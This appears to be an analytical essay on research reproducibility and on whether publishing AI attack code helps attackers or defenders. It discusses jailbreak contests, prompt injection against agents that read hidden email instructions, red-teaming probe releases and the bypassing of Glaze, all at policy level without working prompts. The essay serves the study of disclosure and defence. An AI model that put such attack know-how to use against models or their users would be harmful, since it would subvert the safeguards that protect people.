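The combined toolkit classified more than 72% of papers correctly as reproducible or not, but accuracy depends heavily on the mix of papers. In the full 2023 data, a checker that rejected every paper would be right 82% of the time if "reproducible" meant having code that runs, and 60% of the time if it meant having code at all. The second stage gives a clearer result, as the agent set up only 28% of the artifacts that people had managed to run. The flaw detector scored above 92% for seven kinds of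 flaw, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, but the team had only 30 labelled papers for this part.

Heye and colleagues intend the toolkit to help human evaluators, which seems right at this level of accuracy. An agent that gets a quarter of the working code running saves evaluators much tedious work, and its error logs may help with the rest. Using the text score to reject papers would be riskier, because authors could learn to write in a high-scoring style without improving their code.

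### Insecure code in research artifacts

Code that runs may still be dangerous to the person running it. Researchers recently checked published security artifacts for this danger. The first version of their study covered 509 artifacts, and a later version covered 1,388. Automatic scanners produced 132,431 warnings on the larger set.

The first version reports that 41.60% of findings were relevant to security, which is a percentage of 250 individual warnings, not of artifacts. The team randomly drew five examples of each of the 50 most frequent types of warning, from 119 artifacts in total, and judged 104 of the 250 to be relevant. The later version gives 44.80%, which would be 112 out of 250. Neither figure can be applied to the full set of warnings, because the sample weighted common and less common types equally and left out the rare ones.

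The 104 warnings classed as relevant to security also varied in seriousness. Fifty concerned poor coding habits that posed no immediate threat. Another 20 flagged deliberate choices, such as a private key that a bootloader project included for testing. The remaining 34, or 13.6% of the sample, flagged code that could be dangerous, depending on how it was used. For example, a program for identifying the software on a remote machine inserted the machine's address directly into a system command, so an attacker who supplied the address could add their own commands.

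So the study shows that risky code recurs in research artifacts, but not how often an artifact would endanger an ordinary user.

The team also had language models sort the warnings. An agent using GPT-4o agreed with the human judgement of whether a warning was relevant in 84.8% of cases, at a cost of about six cents per warning, but it correctly identified none of the 20 deliberate cases. In the later version, an agent using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 reached 94.4%. GLM-5.2 reached 59.6% in the same role, barely above the 55% that would result from dismissing every warning.

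### Do papers with code get more citations?

If sharing code helps other researchers, papers with code might attract more citations. *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (Raff, 2022) found that they tend to. Raff modelled how quickly each paper gathered citations, instead of comparing totals after a fixed period. Reproducible papers probably also had more citations in machine learning and medicine, but other fields showed no apparent relationship. The only earlier study he knew of had concluded that work which failed to reproduce was cited more, so the answer depends on the method.

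*Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023) reports a survey of journals in which one respondent described an average of 15% more citations after one year and 33% after two. These figures appear not to be adjusted for differences between the papers, so they can't be used to estimate the effect of sharing.

Papers with code might have been cited more even without it. Suppose 100 papers come from famous laboratories and get 50 citations each, and another 100 come from obscure ones and get 10 each. Releasing code has no effect on citations, but 80 of the papers from famous laboratories have code and only 20 of the others do. Papers with code then average 42 citations, and papers without it average 18. A reader who saw only these averages would think that releasing code more than doubled a paper's citations.

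Fame is only one possible cause. Careful researchers may be more willing to show their code, well-funded groups can pay someone to tidy it up, and popular topics attract both citations and pressure to share. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) reports that Raff, in an earlier attempt to reproduce 255 papers independently, found no significant relationship between whether a paper's code had been released and whether he succeeded. If careful groups were much more likely to share, papers with released code should have been easier to reproduce, so the result counts somewhat against carefulness as the cause, but it doesn't test the effects of fame, funding or topic popularity.

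Better designs exist, though each has its own weakness:

- Researchers can compare papers from the same group, conference, year and topic. This removes the differences they can measure, but a group may still release code only for the work it is proudest of.
- They can follow papers whose authors released code some time after publication and see whether citations sped up afterwards. However, authors may release code because a paper is already becoming popular.
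- They can use a change in conference rules, comparing papers before and after it with papers from conferences that changed nothing. For this to work, the rule has to change how much people share, and Vansteenhuyse's team found that such rules often didn't.
- They can offer help with packaging code to a random selection of authors and compare the citations of everyone who got the offer with those of everyone who didn't. Chance then decides who gets help, so fame and quality should balance out. It would be expensive, and the offer would have to persuade enough authors who would otherwise have kept their code private.

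USENIX's stricter rule for 2026 may be a good opportunity for the third design, but the citations will take a few years to accumulate.

### Citations and actual use

Even a reliable effect on citations wouldn't show that anyone had used the code, because people can cite a paper without opening its repository. *Decade-long Utilization Patterns of ICSE Technical Papers and Associated Artifacts* (2024) compared citations and use for papers at a leading software engineering conference. Some of the most cited papers were also among the most starred or copied on GitHub, but none topped the lists for Zenodo or Figshare, two archives where researchers deposit files permanently. GitHub offers more ways to measure popularity, which may partly explain the difference, but the result still means that citations are a poor substitute for counting use.

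The direct evidence on reuse is mostly discouraging. *Position Paper*, an opinion piece calling for "living artifacts" in cybersecurity, argues that evaluation committees have improved the availability and quality of artifacts but have not yet increased reuse or led separate teams to build on each other's work. A 2026 study of fuzzers, programs that find bugs by feeding software unusual inputs, examined 60 papers that extended AFL or its successor AFL++, both open-source fuzzers. It found that the original projects had adopted few of the improvements. The main obstacles were results that couldn't be reproduced, complicated dependencies and small practical benefits.

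Robustness testing probably does better than this in one respect, because Croce and Hein's re-tests and the later RobustBench comparisons needed only trained models that researchers could load and attack. That is much easier than merging a research prototype into software that other people have to maintain.

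## Whether publishing attack code helps attackers or defenders

Code that tests a model's robustness works by making the model fail, so an attacker may be able to use it too. Security researchers call such tools dual use. Much of the debate over publishing them comes from an older debate about exploit code, which takes advantage of a flaw in ordinary software.

### What tips the balance

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked when publishing a finding gives more help to people who want to misuse it than to people trying to stop them. They left out the other benefits of open science, so a paper that does badly on their criteria may still be worth publishing.

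They first ask whether attackers would have gained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other. If so, publication does little extra harm. They don't accept the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same result, because every group could make the same excuse. They advise researchers to ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow.

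The next factor is who can use the finding. Publication helps attackers most if they are skilled enough to apply the finding but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone". Suppose 100 people want to misuse an attack. Five could invent it alone, another 15 could build it from a description, another 50 could only run finished code, and 30 couldn't do any of these. A paper without code raises the number of capable attackers from 5 to 20, and releasing the code raises it to 70.

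Publication helps defenders if they didn't already know about the problem, more people start working on it, and a fix can reach everyone affected. The last condition can be hard to meet. In 2003, a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, one building at a time.

The table applies these factors to a software bug and to a weakness in a language model that has no known general fix.

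| Factor | Patchable software bug | Model weakness without a general fix |
|---|---|---|
| Could attackers find it anyway? | Often, since bugs are plentiful and easier to find than new scientific results | Often for a simple trick prompt, less often for an attack that needs optimisation |
| Who can use it? | Anyone who can run the exploit code | Anyone who can copy a prompt, but some attacks need the model's parameters |
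| Does a fix exist? | Usually within weeks, and it removes the bug | Developers can block known prompts, but related ones may still work |
| Does the fix spread? | Quickly, through automatic updates | Quickly on a hosted model, but not to copies that people have already downloaded |

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would be bad for security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than for software bugs. Most of their examples involve people using AI against society. In one, criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, which worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit they can't easily change. Robustness tools instead attack the AI itself, which is probably somewhat easier to defend because a company can change its own model.

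The answers in the table can also change over time. Gray Swan, a company that runs contests in which people try to make AI models break their rules, launched its first public contest in September 2024. Its chief executive told Fortune that skilled contestants could usually beat even the best-protected models within about a day, and that the top performer was a lawyer. According to Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, attacking agents now takes much more technical skill, and fewer people are able and willing to do it. If so, published attacks help people more today than they did in 2024, when people could have found most of them on their own.

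### The cases for openness and restraint

Supporters of openness argue that secrecy rarely lasts. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version, partly to show that withholding the model was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that a policy should consider all potential wrongdoers, including the many who couldn't rebuild the model themselves. This reply works for an attack that takes skill to rebuild, but not for a prompt already circulating online.

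Publishing attack code also gives defenders the tests they need. The re-tests of image defences, for example, depended on strong attacks. Defenders could in principle get attack code privately, but then someone has to decide who counts as a defender. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees makes it easier to get into the company's access programmes.

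Publishing working attack code lowers the skill an attacker needs, which is the case for restraint. It also lowers the skill a defender needs, since a small company without security researchers can run garak but couldn't have written it. However, an attacker needs to find only one failure, while a defender who finds one still has to address it.

Fixes also take time, and some model weaknesses may never be fixed. Even without a fix, people can act on a warning. A company that learns its agent follows instructions hidden in emails can deny the agent access to the company's bank account. Shevlane and Dafoe are wary of the argument that informed users can protect themselves, because users may have no good alternative. But the argument is more convincing for a company that controls what its agent may do than for someone who gets a fake phone call.

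### What happens after people publish exploit code

The most direct evidence is Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction* (2021). Kenna, which sold software for managing security flaws, commissioned the Cyentia Institute to analyse almost 60,000 flaws published between 2017 and 2020. Public exploit code existed for 6.5% of them, attackers had exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% were in both groups. Attackers had therefore exploited about 20% of the flaws with public code and 2.6% of those without it. But almost two thirds of the exploited flaws had no known public code.

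Among the exploited flaws, those with public exploit code had nearly 15 times as much recorded attack activity, spread over six times as many organisations. Attacks came an average of 98 days earlier when the code came out before the patch than when the patch came first. Publishing code early didn't seem to speed up repairs, since organisations took an average of 63 days to fix flaws whose exploit code came first, compared with 53 days for those whose patch came first.

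Kenna Security claimed to have ruled out every other explanation for the 98 days, but it tested only whether early code led to faster repairs or faster detection. Serious flaws in popular software may attract both researchers who write exploit code and criminals. Security sensors also recognise many attacks by known patterns, which are easier to write when the code is public. Some of the 15-fold difference may therefore come from sensors catching a larger share of attacks.

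Another problem with the 98-day figure is that the analysts counted from the date of the patch. Suppose two flaws become public on 1 January, and attacks on both begin on 1 March. One flaw gets a patch on 1 January and the other on 20 February. Counting from the patch, attacks on the first began after 59 days and attacks on the second after nine. Flaws whose exploit code comes first may have late patches, which would account for some of the shift.

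There could also be a bias in the other direction. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) suggests that people may withhold code for some flaws because nobody can fix them promptly. If the most dangerous code stays private, published code will look safer than exploit code in general.

Recorded exploitation dates are often unreliable. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) collected records of 3,758 exploited flaws and found a dated public exploit for 36.4% of them, close to Kenna's figure of about a third. For most of the flaws, the earliest exploitation date was only the day a catalogue listed the flaw, and 1,041 of the dates fell on days when a catalogue was adding a backlog. One data collector had also recorded the publication of exploit code as an attack, which affected 40% of the exploitation dates in the first version of the analysis.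 Bonhomme and Dulaunoy corrected this, but a similar mistake in another study would make attacks appear to begin when the code was published.

Some data suggest that the link between public exploit code and attacks is fairly weak. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026. Among flaws in software from a group of large American technology firms, 4.6% had public exploit code and 2.4% were exploited. Among flaws in software from thousands of other vendors, a slightly larger share, 4.8%, had public code, but only 1.5% were exploited. Whether attackers exploit a flaw seems to depend a great deal on who makes the software and who uses it.

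Attackers can still use published code quickly. In December 2025, they used public code for React2Shell, a flaw in a popular web framework, to target more than 50 organisations within hours, according to SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*, which nonetheless supports publication. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) found public exploits for 3,164 of 75,807 flaws, with a median time to publication of two days.

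Defenders can be quick too. In *The CVE Wayback Machine*, Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023) recorded attacks on 63 flaws using a network of cloud servers that looked like ordinary targets. Counting each flaw once, they found that disclosure worked as it should only 56% of the time. But when they counted individual attacks, they found that existing network filters could have stopped 95%, because most of the traffic came after the filters were ready. The 95% figure depends on organisations installing new filter rules automatically, which many may not do.

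Together, these studies make it likely that public exploit code leads to more attacks, especially when it comes out before a patch, but they don't give a trustworthy estimate of how many more. A better test would be to take similar flaws, choose at random how long to wait before publishing the code for each, and compare the attacks that follow.

### How far this applies to robustness tools

Older attack libraries such as ART and Foolbox probably help criminals much less than ordinary exploit code does. A working software exploit can give a criminal control of a company's computers, while an attack on a research classifier does not, and many of the attacks in these libraries need full access to the model. Prompt injection is closer to an ordinary exploit, because the targeted AI agent may be able to send emails or move money.

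In ordinary software, publishing attack code early does harm mostly before people install the fix. A weakness in a model may have no general fix, so published code can stay useful to attackers for years. But if researchers had to wait for a fix before publishing, such a weakness could stay secret forever, and people would go on trusting the model.

None of the exploit studies above traces a real attack to garak, PyRIT or an image attack library, but none was designed to look for one. They therefore document no misuse from 2025 or 2026, but they can't show that misuse is rare. Longpre and colleagues point out that a model's replies, unlike social media posts, aren't publicly visible. If someone used a public tool to attack a hosted model, the company hosting the model would be much more likely to notice than an outside researcher.

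### Notice, delay and restricted access

Software security researchers usually compromise by telling the developer about a flaw first and publishing later. *Disclosing Proof-of-Concept (PoC) Exploits for Vulnerabilities*, a blog post from the Austrian university JKU, describes a majority consensus for giving everyone involved reasonable time to patch the flaw, or to find a workaround if they can't. Some researchers wait longer before releasing the details. Google's Project Zero, for instance, has given organisations an extra 30 days to install patches.

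Tramèr's team did something similar with the inventors of the image defences it re-tested. For a deployed language model, a fixed deadline makes more sense than waiting for a complete fix. The developer gets time to block the known version of the attack but can't postpone publication indefinitely.

Researchers can also release their work in stages, as the Grover team did with its model for generating fake news articles. The team published the code but at first gave the larger trained versions only to researchers who emailed them, then released everything several months later. A delay like this helps only if defenders have something to prepare in the meantime and the work is hard for attackers to rebuild.

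Researchers can release part of their work and withhold whatever would most help unskilled attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe expect code to matter most to less capable attackers, because experts can often rebuild it from the paper. Trained models matter most to people who can't afford to train their own. Researchers could therefore describe an attack on a language model and report the results without publishing the prompts that worked. Others would then find the results harder to check than those of JailbreakBench, which publishes its prompts and replies. Putting a dataset behind a registration form is less restrictive, but approved users can still share the files.

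Project Glasswing is the largest recent experiment with restricted access. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mosk found that these firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed relative to Chinese technology firms without access. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%.

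This is encouraging for the firms inside the programme, but Anthropic didn't choose them at random, and Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules. We also can't tell from the study what would have happened if everyone had got the model. The restriction clearly disadvantaged Chinese and Russian firms, which couldn't use the model to protect their products, and independent researchers who earn money by reporting flaws, who couldn't use it either. Researchers who had worked only on the chosen firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in most other vendors' software. So they moved to other software instead of giving up, and may have made it safer.

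Gray Swan restricts access according to what people are testing. Anyone can enter its public contests, where the models have their usual safeguards. Kahn reports that it also runs private contests for AI companies, sometimes using models without safeguards, and that it vets participants and has them sign non-disclosure agreements. This seems a sensible way to handle the riskiest tests, although outsiders can't see the results to check them.

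### 0DIN's free and paid tests

Mozilla's 0DIN team has a financial reason to keep some of its attacks private. Its bug bounty programme pays researchers for new ways to attack AI systems. The team released six probes from the programme for free, alongside the scanner's community probes, and keeps nearly 500 for paying customers.

Holding probes back could be responsible if the developers of the affected models are still working on fixes. Mozilla says it will add more probes to the free version as researchers discover and disclose new flaws. But it advertises the private probes as advance notice of attacks "before they're publicly known", which is worth paying for only while others don't have it. Mozilla therefore has both safety and commercial reasons for some delay, and the delay alone can't show which matters more to it.

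Mozilla's announcement doesn't set a maximum delay before probes become free, such as 90 days after it notifies the developer. A deadline would make it easier to tell whether safety is the main reason for the delay. If it is, probes should become free soon after a fix, or at the deadline if there isn't one. Selling the probes also gives people outside the affected companies access to them, so vetting customers carefully matters as much as the delay.

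The business model also has a benefit, since bounties cost money and Mozilla might have fewer attacks to release without paying customers. In its announcement, Mozilla argues that locking its tools away would make 0DIN only "marginally stronger" while leaving the wider internet weaker. That is a good argument for releasing the scanner and the free probes, but it applies equally well to the paid probes once developers have had time to respond.

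### Safe harbour for researchers

Researchers can't disclose a flaw responsibly if they are afraid to look for it. Longpre and colleagues found that the leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws, and that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning. Suspensions were still a problem in 2026 for the research behind *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

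Under one proposal, companies would make two promises. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from legal action by the company if they followed its disclosure policy. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. To keep criminals from abusing this protection, companies could let trusted universities or non-profit organisations decide who gets a protected account. Alternatively, they could give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

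The legal promise is easier to make, because a company can examine what someone did before deciding whether they acted in good faith. Protecting accounts is riskier, because a researcher and a criminal may send the same prompts, and the company has to decide while the account is still active. Relying on universities would help, but it could exclude talented outsiders such as the Melbourne lawyer. They could appeal, but their work would stop while they waited.

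These protections could also improve what researchers publish. Longpre and colleagues observed that researchers had no clear rules about whether to notify a company first or release the prompts that worked, so some shared sensitive findings only with close contacts. This made the work harder to reproduce and delayed public warnings. Companies also differed greatly in how they handled reports and how likely they were to reply.

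An attack that works on one company's model often works on others, so if a researcher tells only one developer before publishing, the others get no warning. A shared reporting system would let the researcher notify all of them at once and agree with them on a single publication date.

### Glaze and the case for secrecy

The tool Glaze makes small changes to an artist's pictures so that image generators trained on them can't copy the artist's style. It uses the same idea as an adversarial example, but to protect people from a model. Its developers let artists download the program but withheld the source code.

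The best argument for withholding code is that knowing how a defence works can help people get around it. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of Grover, a model that generates fake news articles. When its makers used a detector to filter out the articles it could recognise, the remaining ones were harder to detect, which is a reason not to give everyone the detector. Artists are in a weaker position than most defenders because nobody can update the protection on a picture once someone has downloaded it. An imitator can keep the picture and wait for a better attack.

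Withholding the code didn't deter attackers. *Glaze* (2023) reports that several groups tried to bypass the tool within three months of its release. The developers warned artists that Glaze was not a permanent solution, but hoped it would provide some protection while legal and regulatory efforts took effect.

Outside evaluators later found that preparing protected pictures in a certain way largely removed the protection. Glaze's developers then released Glaze 2.0, promising significantly better robustness against the newest models. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), the evaluators repeated some of their experiments with the new version on its highest setting. The changes to the pictures were more visible, but the protection was no better. This result is less certain than their main one because they didn't repeat their full user study.

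Secrecy makes this kind of testing harder. Evaluators who have only the finished program can see what it does to a picture, but if their attack fails, they can't easily tell whether the defence is strong or they made a mistake. Imitators have the same difficulty, but they can move on to another picture, while artists need to know how well the tool works before they post their pictures. The developers could reasonably have kept the code from the public but given it to a few independent evaluators to test each version before its release.
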